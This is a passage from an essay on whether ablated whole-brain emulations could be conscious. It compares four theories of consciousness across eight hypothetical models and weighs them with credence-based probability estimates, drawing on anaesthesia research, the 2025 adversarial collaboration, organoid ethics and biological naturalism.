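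Their brain scans support the distinction. Deep sleep and propofol changed the connections between regions in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two patterns of change. A program trained to tell deep sleep from wakefulness could tell propofol anaesthesia from wakefulness almost as well, and vice versa. Neither version worked on unresponsive patients with brain injuries. Despite the similarities, a loud noise can wake someone from deep sleep but not from surgical anaesthesia. A researcher who judged her simulation by its resemblance to an anaesthetised brain might therefore have one that a strong signal could wake.

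Even under anaesthesia, a signal from one small structure can overcome the drug while it is still acting on the brain's cells. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) measured how much the past activity of two brain regions together predicts their future activity, beyond what each region's past predicts about its own. This is a statistic of recorded activity, not the Φ of current integrated information theory. Anaesthetics lowered it in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, except with one drug combination in mice, and it rose again when people recovered. In macaques it also rose when the experimenters stimulated the central thalamus with an electrode, and the animals woke although the anaesthetic was still flowing.

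By analogy, strong input through the simulated thalamus might bring the researcher's model out of its sleep-like state even if nobody changed the parameter that put it there. A detailed emulation could also wake by itself, because it would simulate the chemistry that sets adaptation in a real brain. Its simulated acetylcholine would rise at the end of a simulated night and lower adaptation. To prevent this, she would have to hold adaptation constant regardless of the simulated chemistry, which would make the model a less faithful copy.

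The sleep-like state may still include experience. Simulated slow waves alternate between silence and intense firing, and nobody knows whether a fraction of a second of firing could support a brief experience. People woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams. Increasing adaptation in the simulation might lengthen the silences, but the models cannot be used to find a level at which experience would certainly end, because their designers chose the settings to imitate brain activity.

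Cutting out a simulated thalamus can be easier to reverse than the same damage in a living brain. An adult whose thalamus is destroyed can't grow another, and the isolated hemispheres in Colombo and colleagues' study were still producing slow waves years after surgery. But if a researcher keeps a copy of the intact model, reconnecting the thalamus may take her no longer than changing adaptation from 120 back to 5. Someone else might also compensate for the cut without reconnecting anything, since Sacha and colleagues' model reaches a wake-like state with no thalamus. Rewiring isn't necessarily permanent either, since Castro and colleagues could still make a randomly rewired cortex ignite by strengthening its connections.

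If the only aim is to prevent suffering, a capacity for consciousness does no harm while it is dormant. Being able to wake up later doesn't make a completely unconscious patient suffer during an operation. But people keep their other moral claims when they fall asleep. If Linssen and Koene are right that a detailed copy of a human brain might have a claim to human rights, keeping it asleep indefinitely could wrong it even if it never felt anything. A model that had never been able to wake would not obviously have such a claim.

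The sleep-like state also limits what the researcher can learn. In Sacha and colleagues' simulated sleep, a pulse to one region reached few others. If she weakened synapses in the hippocampus of a model in that state, the change might appear harmless only because its effects could not spread. Her patients are awake when their memories trouble them, so to find out what the treatment would do to them, she would eventually have to lower the adaptation and run the model in the wake-like state she was trying to avoid.

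## How the theories judge the same eight models

So far the memory researcher has considered each removal mainly in the light of the theory that suggested it. But a model that one theorist regards as safe may seem fully conscious to another, so she needs to compare the theories on the same cases. Suppose she has a faithful emulation of one person's brain in its wake-like state, and makes seven altered versions of it:

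- Model A is the intact emulation.
- Model B lacks long-range feedback. The frontal and parietal areas no longer send signals back to the sensory areas, but shorter loops remain, including those between neighbouring visual areas and those inside the hippocampus.
- Model C lacks all feedback. A neuron's signals have no path by which to return to it.
- Model D has no loops either, but it behaves exactly like A. It is A unfolded into one layer per time step, with enough layers to last the whole experiment.
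- Model E lacks self-monitoring. The researcher has somehow found the states that represent the model's own states, and has deleted only those.
- Model F has no connections between the thalamus and the cortex. Its other settings are the same as A's.
- Model G has all its connections, but its settings imitate deep sleep.
- Model H combines the cuts made in B, C, E and F with the settings of G. It leaves out the rewrite in D, because a network without loops has nothing to unfold.

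In the table below, "yes" means the model would be conscious if the theory were right. A verdict is "stated" if proponents have given it for a system of that kind, "inferred" if it follows from what the theory requires, and "disputed" if proponents disagree or versions of the theory imply different verdicts. "Open" means the theory isn't specific enough to decide the case. Brain-like hardware is a machine with a separate circuit for every neuron and a physical connection for every synapse.

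| Model | Global workspace | Recurrent processing | Higher-order | Integrated information, ordinary computer | Integrated information, brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: intact | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| B: no long-range feedback | No (stated) | Yes (stated) | Probably yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) |
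| C: no feedback | No (inferred) | No (stated) | Open | No (inferred) | No (stated) |
| D: feedforward, same behaviour | Disputed | Disputed | Yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (stated) |
| E: no self-monitoring | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | No (stated) | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| F: no thalamic connections | Disputed | Probably yes (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) | No (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) |
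| G: simulated deep sleep | No, while it lasts (inferred) | Open | Open | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |
| H: everything removed | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

The table is based on the assumptions that workspace theory covers experience as well as access, and that a program can have a workspace, a feedback loop or a higher-order state. The second assumption sets aside Lamme's biological reading of his theory, on which no simulation is conscious. A "no" for an ordinary computer does not rule out the tiny complexes that Tononi and Koch expect to find in any processor.

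On an ordinary computer, all four theories agree about only one of the eight models, H. Integrated information theory classifies every program on such a computer as unconscious, and H is the only model that the other three theories all classify the same way. On brain-like hardware, the theories agree about two models, classifying the intact one as conscious and H as unconscious. They nearly agree about model C, but a higher-order theorist could object. No model that keeps the hippocampal loops needed for recall is unconscious under all four theories.

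Proponents have rarely discussed whole-brain emulations, so most of the "yes" answers for A are inferences, though fairly safe ones. Schwitzgebel points out that Stanislas Dehaene, the best-known defender of workspace theory, and Hakwan Lau, a leading defender of higher-order theory, co-wrote a 2017 article arguing that self-driving cars could become conscious with a few straightforward changes. Anyone who accepts that a modified car could be conscious should also accept that a working copy of a human brain could be.

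Workspace theory probably counts E as conscious because it doesn't require a monitor. In *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates*, Zacks and Jablonka (2023) list the five categories of processor that Dehaene and his colleagues connect to the workspace: perception, motor control, memory, value and attention. Model E still has all five. F is harder to judge because it keeps the long links within the cortex that Dehaene and Changeux think are essential, but Baars tentatively placed the workspace in the thalamus.

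The cells for deep sleep are "open" for different reasons. Neurons in model G still send signals around local loops whenever they fire, and Lamme's theory doesn't specify whether that is enough for consciousness in a brain that isn't awake. The answer on Rosenthal's theory depends on whether any higher-order thoughts occur during simulated sleep, and nobody knows where in the activity to look for them. Integrated information theory counts silent neurons if they are ready to respond, but strong adaptation makes them less ready, so G should have less integration than A on brain-like hardware. "Probably not" is a guess about how much less, since nobody can calculate Φ for a network of that size.

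### Long-range feedback

Model B divides the theories more clearly than any other, and the disagreement is about where in the brain consciousness arises.

According to workspace theory, B can't be conscious because ignition needs signals in both directions, and B has only upward signals. Signals from a sight or sound could still reach the frontal areas and perhaps trigger a response, but nothing would sustain them there. The workspace also couldn't broadcast to every processor, because the sensory processors would receive nothing back.

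Lamme would see no reason to doubt that B is conscious, because the loops within its visual system are complete. A supporter of integrated information theory would probably agree if the model ran on brain-like hardware. The theory's proponents expect the main complex in a human brain to lie mostly at the back of the cortex, in a "hot zone" where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Frontal areas that receive signals from this zone but send none back drop out of the complex, and the zone itself changes little. Some of the parietal connections that B lacks may belong to the zone, so the complex might shrink.

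Higher-order theorists, like workspace theorists, usually emphasise the prefrontal cortex, but they have less reason to reject B. A prefrontal monitor needs information about activity in the sensory areas, which the forward connections can carry. Neither Rosenthal's higher-order thought nor Lau's judgement about whether a signal is genuine has to send anything back. Kriegel's version might give a different answer, because he treats the awareness of a state as part of that state. If the state extends over distant areas, cutting the links between them might break it up.

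These verdicts depend on which connections the researcher removes. If she also removed the feedback from V5 to V1, the model would lose the kind of loop Lamme has in mind and keep only the loops within each area. He counts exchanges between neighbouring neurons as local recurrence, but his evidence comes mostly from feedback between areas, so it isn't clear what he should say about that model. The small network in which Dehaene and Changeux disabled all top-down connections was closer to this version than to B.

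The "no" from workspace theory also depends on the workspace being in the cortex, where theorists usually place it. Fish have no neocortex, so if they are conscious and the theory is right, their workspace must be somewhere else. Zacks and Jablonka propose that the workspace in early vertebrates was the event memory system, located in the structure that corresponds to the hippocampus. Their claim is about fish and their ancestors, not people, but if the human hippocampus kept even a little of that role, cutting the long-range feedback in the cortex would leave a small workspace in the structure the memory researcher is studying.

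### The same behaviour without loops

Model D separates the theories in another way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* classifies theories by the level of description they treat as critical for consciousness. The coarsest level is behaviour, followed by the computation that produces the behaviour, and then the physical causal structure that carries out the computation. Two finer levels describe how an organism maintains itself and how it interacts with its surroundings.

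Unfolding a network preserves its behaviour and, arguably, its computation, but changes a physical network's causal structure. So a behaviourist must treat D like A, while a supporter of integrated information theory must treat them differently on brain-like hardware. The paper lists higher-order theory only at the level of computation, which supports a "yes" for D. Each state in A has a counterpart in one of D's layers, and a state in a later layer can represent one in an earlier layer.

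The paper classifies both workspace theory and recurrent processing theory in two ways, as claims about computation and as claims about causal structure, which is why it is disputed what they imply about D. If workspace theory is about computation, D has a workspace, as Doerig and colleagues have argued. If it is about causal structure, D lacks one, because a workspace needs neurons that keep each other active and no neuron in D is active for more than one step.

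A theorist who prefers the second reading can't apply it only to D. The intact model has no physical loops on an ordinary computer either, so the theorist would have to answer "no" for every model there, as supporters of integrated information theory do. D is therefore no safer than A on such a machine under either reading. The paper also lists a computational version of integrated information theory, whose verdicts for an ordinary computer would presumably match those for brain-like hardware. The table omits this version because Tononi and Koch reject the idea behind it.

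### Removals that bring others with them

The researcher can't treat the removals as separate items on a list, because some of them include others.

Removing all feedback includes removing long-range feedback, so C lacks everything that B lacks. It also breaks the coupling between thalamus and cortex, because signals between the two run in loops, and breaking every loop means cutting the traffic in at least one direction. Ignition becomes impossible because no activity can sustain itself. This single change therefore removes the markers proposed by workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and, on brain-like hardware, integrated information theory. B does not lack everything that C lacks, since it has no broadcast but keeps its local loops.

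Simulated deep sleep means very little in a model without loops. The slow waves in Sacha and colleagues' model came from patches of cortex whose activity sustained itself until the neurons fatigued. Without loops, a patch can't sustain its activity, so raising the adaptation in H makes its neurons harder to excite but shouldn't produce slow waves. A researcher therefore couldn't use slow waves to check whether H was "asleep".

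The way she removes self-monitoring affects what else the model loses. Model E requires that she can find and delete the monitoring states alone. If she disconnected a whole prefrontal region instead, the model might also lose its working workspace, since Zacks and Jablonka describe prefrontal areas as hubs whose loss does disproportionate damage to the network. Removing long-range feedback, however, leaves the monitor in place.

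Simulated deep sleep suppresses broadcast without removing any connections, because a signal that starts in one region fades before it reaches the others. Disconnecting the thalamus doesn't necessarily put a simulated cortex to sleep, so building F may not produce G.

H therefore contains more cuts than the four theories require. Under all four, a model with no feedback and no monitor would count as not conscious, whatever state it was in and whether or not it had a thalamus. The remaining changes could matter only on some other view of consciousness. A model that lacked long-range feedback and a monitor but kept its other loops would count as not conscious under workspace theory and higher-order theory, and also under integrated information theory if it ran on an ordinary computer. Of the four, only Lamme's theory would not rule out consciousness in that model. The design would suit the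 memory researcher because the hippocampus could still complete a memory from a partial cue.

### The 2025 test of two theories

She would not need to satisfy every theory if experiments had eliminated some of them. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious attempt so far to do this, an adversarial collaboration. Proponents of both theories and a group of neutral researchers agreed on the experiment, the predictions and the standards for passing before anyone collected data. Only neutral teams ran the experiment and analysed the results.

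The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown clearly for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They watched for a few target pictures, so only some categories mattered to the task in any block of trials. The researchers measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people and with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of active neurons, in 102. They recorded from electrodes inside the skull in the other 34, who were patients. They worked out their methods on a third of the data, then tested the predictions on the rest.

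One set of predictions concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. Both theories expected it at the back of the cortex, but workspace theory also requires it in the prefrontal cortex. A computer program analyzing recordings from the implanted electrodes could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using activity at the back and about 70% using prefrontal activity. It could tell which way a face was turned only from activity at the back. This was a problem for workspace theory, because people see which way a face is turned and the agreed standard required both kinds of information in the prefrontal cortex. Adding prefrontal data to the data from the back never made the program more accurate, which both theories could accept.

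Another set of predictions concerned how the brain maintains an experience. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the cortex for as long as the picture stayed on the screen. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared, with the content stored in between without sustained activity. Of 657 electrodes at the back, 25 showed activity that lasted as long as the picture. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts in the main analysis. A later exploratory analysis found one that responded at both times, but earlier than predicted.

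The third set of predictions concerned which areas work together. Integrated information theory predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas specialised for faces or objects throughout the experience. The researchers found only brief synchronisation, at lower frequencies than predicted, and this was mostly a side effect of both areas responding to the picture. Workspace theory predicted brief synchronisation between the specialised areas and the prefrontal cortex, but this prediction also failed on the agreed measure. The implanted electrodes did show a prefrontal link at about the predicted time on a different measure, which tracks whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together.

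Each theory therefore failed a test that its own proponents had approved. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that workspace theorists can't blame the missing second burst on insensitive equipment, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared, and other areas responded clearly when the pictures disappeared. The collaboration did not reject either theory. Proponents of integrated information theory accept that the synchronisation they predicted did not appear, but think the other results support their view that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. Workspace theorists have published their own interpretation.

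Even a clear win for one theory wouldn't have settled which verdicts in the table are right. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the core of each theory, broadcast for global workspace theory and integrated information for integrated information theory, is very hard to test directly. They tested the parts of the brain that each theory associates with its core. Proponents could respond to the failures by placing the workspace or the main complex elsewhere in the brain, without changing the core. The verdicts on C and D come entirely from the core, so they would stay the same.

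B is the exception because the verdicts on it depend on location. If workspace theorists decided that a workspace could operate at the back of the brain without the prefrontal cortex, cutting the feedback from frontal areas might leave broadcast intact, and their "no" would become doubtful. The researcher should therefore be a little less sure than before the experiment that B lacks a workspace.

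The experiment also didn't remove any brain process. The participants were awake and saw all the pictures clearly, so the results concern what accompanies experience in an intact brain. They can't show what a brain would experience without its prefrontal bursts or its feedback. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up, now under way, meant to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates. Its authors include prominent supporters of both theories.

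### Weighting the verdicts

The researcher has to decide what to run before anyone settles these disagreements. She could choose the theory she finds most convincing and follow its verdicts, but she would then treat a 40% favourite as if it were certain. A better approach is to give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 100%, and let each one count in proportion:

chance that the model is conscious = sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × chance that the model is conscious if the theory is right)

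The credences have to add up to 100%, so she must include a share for all the views she hasn't considered. The following numbers are invented, and they apply to models running on an ordinary computer.

| View | Credence | Chance that B is conscious if the view is right | Contribution to B | Chance that H is conscious if the view is right | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 1% | 0.30% |
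| Recurrent processing | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 1% | 0.15% |
| Higher-order | 20% | 70% | 14.0% | 1% | 0.20% |
| Integrated information | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| All other views | 25% | 40% | 10.0% | 20% | 5.00% |
| Total | 100% | | 39.1% | | 5.75% |

The small chances allow for mistakes, such as a connection she forgot to cut or a misreading of the theory. With these numbers, B has a 39% chance of being conscious, although it isn't conscious according to the theory she favours most.

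The figure for B depends heavily on how she divides her credence among the four theories. Moving the whole 75% to integrated information theory would lower the total to about 11%, while moving it to recurrent processing theory would raise it to about 78%. Brain-like hardware might also increase B's chance under integrated information theory from 1% to 80%, which would bring the original total to about 47%.

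None of this affects H. The four theories all give it a 1% chance, so moving credence among them leaves the total at 5.75%. Almost nine-tenths of that comes from the last row, for other views. If she gave those views 50% of her credence instead of 25%, the total would be 10.5%, and if she gave them 10%, it would be 2.9%. The total is just as sensitive to what she thinks those views imply. Keeping the credence at 25% but raising the chance on other views from 20% to 60% would bring the total to almost 16%.

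Removing more features can't reduce this remainder unless those features also matter on the other views. Once the researcher has satisfied the four theories, she still has to judge how likely it is that all four are wrong, and what she should expect if they are. The number of rival theories is some reason not to make the remainder tiny. Of the 68 articles that Sattin and colleagues reviewed, the largest group, 12, was about quantum theories of consciousness, ahead of workspace theory with 9 and integrated information theory with 8. These counts don't measure how likely a theory is to be true, but they show how much the four families leave out. Some of the other views don't increase the risk, because on them only living tissue can be conscious, and each of the eight models would have a near-zero chance of being conscious.

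The calculation can help the researcher choose what to remove. Suppose she starts from B and cuts the remaining loops, which lowers the model's chance under recurrent processing theory to 1%. If nothing else in the table changed, the total would fall from 39% to about 26%. Removing the monitor instead would lower it to about 25%. On these numbers the two changes reduce the risk about equally, but she would have good reason to try removing the monitor first, because that leaves the hippocampal loops intact and she can still study recall.

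The 39% chance that B is conscious mostly reflects uncertainty about which theory is right. That uncertainty is the same for every run, so if she runs B a hundred times, probably either nearly all of the runs would be conscious or none would, rather than about 39. More runs therefore don't average out the risk, and they increase the harm if B is conscious.

A conscious model could feel nothing unpleasant, so the total also isn't the chance that it suffers. If she is testing what happens when a model recalls an assault, she should assume that any experience would be bad. If she is only playing it a tone, even a fairly high chance of consciousness may be acceptable. She can't work out from the calculation how much risk her patients' treatment would justify.

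### Published attempts

Researchers have published versions of this method, though not for brain simulations with parts removed. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) combines thirteen views, which range from scientific theories to looser ideas, such as that a system is conscious if it seems like a person. It breaks each view into general features, such as self-modelling, and links these to 206 indicators that an expert can judge. An indicator might be whether a system represents itself differently from other things. For each view, the model starts with the same one-in-six chance that a system is conscious and raises or lowers it according to the indicators. It then averages the thirteen results.

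With equal weights, the averages were 0.85 for humans, 0.47 for chickens, 0.08 for the language models of 2024, and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Weighting the views by how plausible thirteen experts found them changed only the figure for chickens, to 0.49, although the weights differed. The view that stresses similarity to living brains, for example, got about three times the weight of the one based on electromagnetic fields.

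Shiller and colleagues explain that their method gives humans only an 85% probability of being conscious because it leaves out what people know from their own experience and starts from an arbitrary probability of one in six. Starting from one in two raises the result to 95%. They advise against taking the absolute numbers at face value, but they found that the four systems stayed in the same order whatever starting point they used. The memory researcher can likewise be more confident in ranking H as less likely to be conscious than B than in either figure, 39% or 5.75%. The expert judgements are also limited, since only one person filled in the survey for humans and two for chickens.

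*From cacophony to hierarchy* averages over its five levels of description instead of over individual theories. It also lets evidence at one level affect the others, on the grounds that systems with the right fine-grained organisation usually have the right computation and behaviour too. It illustrates the method with made-up patterns of indicators. A human with every indicator scores 1.000 however one divides the credence among the levels, and a thermostat scores 0.000. A language model described by an optimist scores 0.397 with equal weights, 0.793 with 40% of the credence on each of the two coarsest levels, and 0.099 with 40% on each of the two finest. B and H differ in the same way, because the weights matter only where the views disagree.

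The paper also warns that if an indicator can't be measured in a system, its apparent absence should leave the probability that the system is conscious unchanged. This applies to H, which has lost the connections through which it might report an experience. The researcher therefore shouldn't treat its silence as further evidence that it feels nothing.

Neither method deals fully with the remainder, on which the answer for H depends. The credences for the five levels add up to 100%, so a system that fails at every level scores close to zero, and no share is left for the possibility that consciousness depends on something the levels miss. Shiller and colleagues cover more views than the memory researcher's four, but their weights also add up to 100%. They list missing views, and views nobody has thought of yet, among their model's limitations. A researcher who used either method on H would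 have to add a share for the remainder herself.

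## Whether a missing feature shows that a model is not conscious

Even model H, with everything removed, had a small chance of being conscious in the memory researcher's calculation, because all four theories could be wrong. To judge how large that chance is, she has to examine the argument behind her plan:

1. Some feature, such as broadcast, is necessary for consciousness.
2. The model lacks this feature.
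3. Therefore the model is not conscious.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the strength of the argument depends on how sure she can be of them. If she is 80% sure that broadcast is necessary and, independently, 90% sure that her model has no broadcast, she can be at least 72% sure that the model is not conscious. The figure may be higher, because the model might lack consciousness for some other reason.

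### Is the feature necessary outside human brains?

Almost all the evidence that a feature is necessary for consciousness comes from people who can say what they experienced. If everyone who lost the feature also lost consciousness, this would show that human brains need it to be conscious, but not that every system does. Similarly, people need lungs to take in oxygen, but most fish use gills instead.

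In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) turn this worry into a test for theories, called the other systems argument. A theory should predict which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on signals between the thalamus and the cortex must say whether animals without a thalamus are conscious. They must also account for a patient whose scan shows a greatly reduced brain volume but who lives a normal life. They could reply that the patient must have something equivalent to the usual thalamus and cortex, since an adult who loses these becomes unconscious. But then consciousness would require only what the patient's brain and a typical brain have in common, and they would need to specify what that is.

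The scan shows how much tissue there is but not which connections survive, so it proves little. In a simulation, however, a modeller can build as many equivalent versions as she likes. Doerig and colleagues compare the problem to explaining Microsoft Word by describing its Windows version. The Windows code is enough to run Word, but a Mac runs it with different code.

The researcher therefore has to choose how broadly to describe the feature she removes. If she describes it narrowly, as the fibres between thalamus and cortex, she can easily confirm that they are gone, but something else might serve the same function. If she describes it broadly, as anything that lets distant processes share information, it is more plausible that consciousness requires it, but much harder to show that the model lacks it.

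The second premise can also become false during the experiment. The surviving neurons in Achilli and colleagues' workspace reorganised after small lesions, and some of He and Wu's networks used a second route when the first one failed. The researcher could hold every synapse fixed to stop the model from relearning what she removed. But her patients' brains would keep adapting for weeks after the treatment, and she couldn't study that adaptation in a model with fixed synapses.

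### Feeling without a cortex

The four theories mostly locate human consciousness in the cortex and its connections. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued in 2007 that the upper part of the brainstem, the stalk at the base of the brain, can support a basic form of consciousness without the cortex. On his account, this region combines information about an animal's surroundings, needs and possible actions so that the animal can choose one action at a time. He held that the cortex adds detail to this experience but does not create it.

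Merker's best-known evidence concerns children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of their cortex before birth and have fluid in its place. He spent time with several of these children and their families. The children were awake and alert, smiled and laughed, cried when something upset them, and responded differently to familiar and unfamiliar people. Most such children have some cortex left, which could explain their behaviour, but Merker argued that the remnants don't match what the children can do. The children tend to hear better than they see, although the surviving tissue is more often in visual areas than in auditory ones.

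The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has developed a similar view. He thinks feeling is the most basic kind of consciousness, and that it arises in the upper brainstem to register how well the body is meeting its needs. He points out that a very small injury there can cause a coma, whereas people remain conscious after losing large areas of cortex.

The evidence from coma is ambiguous because the brainstem may only switch on a cortex that produces consciousness, much as a power cable lets a radio play without producing the music. The evidence from the children is harder to dismiss. They can't describe any experience, so their smiles and cries could in principle be unconscious, but the same is true of newborn babies, and doctors no longer withhold anaesthesia from newborns on those grounds.

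If Merker or Solms is right, the researcher has been removing the wrong parts. Her best compromise was a model without long-range feedback or a monitor but with its other loops. That model still has a complete simulated brainstem, so on this view it could still feel fear. She would do better to leave the brainstem out, as simulations of the cortex alone already do, but her model would then lack the cells that release chemicals affecting how strongly people remember frightening events.

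Model H should be safer on this view, because its brainstem has no loops either. But if she connected H to a simulated body, she could accidentally create a loop. Signals from the brainstem would speed up the simulated heart, and sensors would send signals about the faster heartbeat back to the brainstem. H would then no longer meet its definition, even though she had restored no connections inside the brain.

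### Models that are not alive

Other views give the researcher a reason to stop worrying about all eight models. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life might not have to be based on carbon. He also doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, but says it might have to be closer to a living thing than an ordinary digital computer is.

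He challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. A digital computer carries out algorithms, in which the order of the steps matters but the time between them does not. Brains may depend on processes that an algorithm can only approximate, such as continuously varying electromagnetic fields, precise timing and the spread of chemicals through tissue. Some biological functions also need particular materials, which is why a computer can simulate digestion in great detail without breaking down any food.

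These examples show that a brain might do more than compute, but not that consciousness depends on whatever else it does. A functionalist can add that brains are noisy, so simulation errors smaller than the brain's own random fluctuations are unlikely to determine whether somebody is in pain. Seth could answer that even a perfectly accurate simulation of digestion digests nothing, which would make this the same dispute as the one over Tononi and Koch's simulated star.

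If Seth is right, the researcher can keep the form of her argument and replace broadcast with life. The second premise would be easy to defend, since few people think that a brain simulation on an ordinary computer is alive. The first premise is harder to support. Every system that people agree is conscious is alive, but each also has a nervous system that evolved to control a body. Nobody has been able to remove life while keeping the functional organisation the same, so nobody knows which of the two matters for consciousness.

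On this view, removing broadcast or feedback from a model on an ordinary computer makes no difference to whether it is conscious, because the intact emulation was already unconscious. Integrated information theory has the same implication for a different reason. The view offers similarly limited reassurance, since Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things.

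### The small-network argument

A feature can be necessary for consciousness without being enough for it. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, try to show that the features in many theories are not enough. For each feature they describe a network that has it but that hardly anyone would call conscious:

- Two neurons that excite each other form a recurrent network.
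- Three interconnected neurons can fire in synchrony.
- A thermostat completes a loop between perception and action with two neurons, one that senses the temperature and one that switches the heater.
- Seven neurons are enough for a competition whose winner sustains itself. Three of them compete, three supply the input, and one controls vigilance.
- Nine neurons can score highly on a measure of complexity that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998.

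The nine neurons form three groups of three, with only weak links between the groups. Each neuron's state is a string of bits, and the neurons in a group agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. The total stays below 200 milliseconds however long the string is, so a group can have as many internal states as the designer wants.

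One reply is that these networks lack something else that consciousness requires, most obviously size. But Herzog and colleagues imagine a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think it more conscious than a row of three. Appealing to attention doesn't help either, because a few extra neurons can provide it, and the nine-neuron network is already complex. Doerig and colleagues add that if some further feature does separate brains from these small networks, it may explain more about consciousness than the feature the theory started with.

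Another reply is to accept that the small networks are conscious to a tiny degree. Lamme has taken this position on recurrence, and supporters of integrated information theory take it too. Doerig and colleagues object that no experiment could test the claim. Researchers can compare what happens when a person sees a picture with what happens when she misses it, but nobody can make that comparison in two neurons.

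Some theories can avoid the argument by being vague. If a higher-order thought is just one state that represents another, a tiny network with two stages can have one. If it is a complex process that only human brains carry out, the tiny network can't have one, but the theory can't be used to judge other systems. Doerig and colleagues suspect that several theories can't avoid both problems.

Herzog and colleagues conclude that recurrence, attention and complexity are "often trivially necessary" for consciousness, but their reasoning doesn't let the memory researcher infer that a model without recurrence isn't conscious. They reason that biological neurons hold a signal only briefly, while experience seems to come several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus, so the brain needs loops to keep the information active until then. A computer can store a number for any length of time without any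 simulated neuron sending a signal back.

Their precise claim is also weaker. They write in a footnote that each feature is an indispensable part of some set of conditions that are together sufficient for consciousness, as striking a match is part of one way to start a fire. A model without recurrence doesn't meet a set of conditions that includes recurrence, but it could still be conscious if another set is sufficient without it.

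### One subject or several

If small networks can be conscious, a theory also needs a principled rule for deciding which networks within a larger one count as conscious. Herzog and colleagues imagine connecting two networks of three neurons, each with its own consciousness. The two consciousnesses might merge, remain separate, or be replaced by those of new combinations of neurons. Doerig and colleagues point out that if fewer than ten neurons are enough, a human brain, with its many billions of neurons, may contain billions of conscious subsystems. Integrated information theory counts only the system with the most integrated information among those that overlap, but most theories have no such rule.

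Suppose a researcher wants to end up with no conscious subjects, so she cuts an emulated cortex into 84 isolated regions, each of which keeps its internal loops. She gives each region a 2% chance of having experiences. The expected number of conscious subjects is then 84 × 0.02, or about 1.7, which is more than the single subject she started with. Their experiences would presumably be much simpler than a person's, so the total harm could still be smaller.

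Theories differ about when dividing a model risks leaving conscious pieces. Under a version of recurrent processing theory that accepts tiny conscious networks, every piece that still contains a loop is a candidate, so only a model with no loops avoids the risk entirely. Under workspace theory, a piece would need its own modules and its own bottleneck, which a small region of the hippocampus probably lacks. Under integrated information theory, the pieces would matter only on brain-like hardware, where cutting the links between them would let each one become a complex of its own.

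Fragmentation also makes reports less useful. If one piece of the model can still produce speech, its answers are evidence only about that piece. The same problem arises after a hemispherotomy, when a patient can report on the connected hemisphere but not the isolated one.

### What a silent model shows

Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022) say in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness* that the most straightforward way to find out whether someone is conscious is to ask them. This works only for people who understand the question and can answer. Model H can't answer, so its silence doesn't change the probability that it is conscious. The same applies to any marker that nobody can measure.

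Researchers won't necessarily learn more from a model that can talk. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg suggests that people may have to build a human emulation and ask it, "Do you feel conscious? And are you in pain?" An accurate emulation would say that it felt conscious whichever theory was true, as Tononi's digital twin does in Shanahan's story. A model without self-monitoring might say that it felt nothing, whether or not it did. The researcher would learn little from either answer that she couldn't have predicted from the design.

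She could instead borrow a method from research on anaesthesia. She would run the ablated model, restore what she had removed, and then ask the model what it remembered. If it described a dream that it hadn't made up, she would have good evidence that the ablation had failed. If it described nothing, she would have weaker evidence that the ablation had worked, since the model might have had an experience without storing it. But to do the test, she would have to create the complete, talking emulation she was trying to avoid.

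### The parallel with brain organoids

Biologists have a similar problem with brain organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue grown from stem cells. Lavazza (2021) reports in *'Consciousnessoids'* that organoids reach about 4 or 5 millimetres across and can survive for a year or more. Most have no blood vessels, body or senses. Like an ablated model, an organoid has some of a brain's features, lacks many others, and can't tell anyone how it feels.

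Theories of consciousness differ about organoids as much as about simulations. Niikawa and colleagues classify integrated information theory as liberal, since it allows even present organoids to be conscious if they contain feedback loops. On higher-order theory, whether an organoid is conscious depends on its development, since it would have to represent its own states as well as the outside world. The enactive theory is conservative because it requires a body that interacts skilfully with its surroundings, which rules out consciousness in an organoid in a dish, however elaborate the tissue becomes.

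On the enactive theory, the researcher could keep her model from being conscious by giving it no body, without changing its brain. A biological naturalist might treat an organoid's human genes and development as evidence that it is conscious, while denying that any emulation on an ordinary computer is. So an organoid with no recognisable behaviour could seem a better candidate for consciousness than an emulation that talks.

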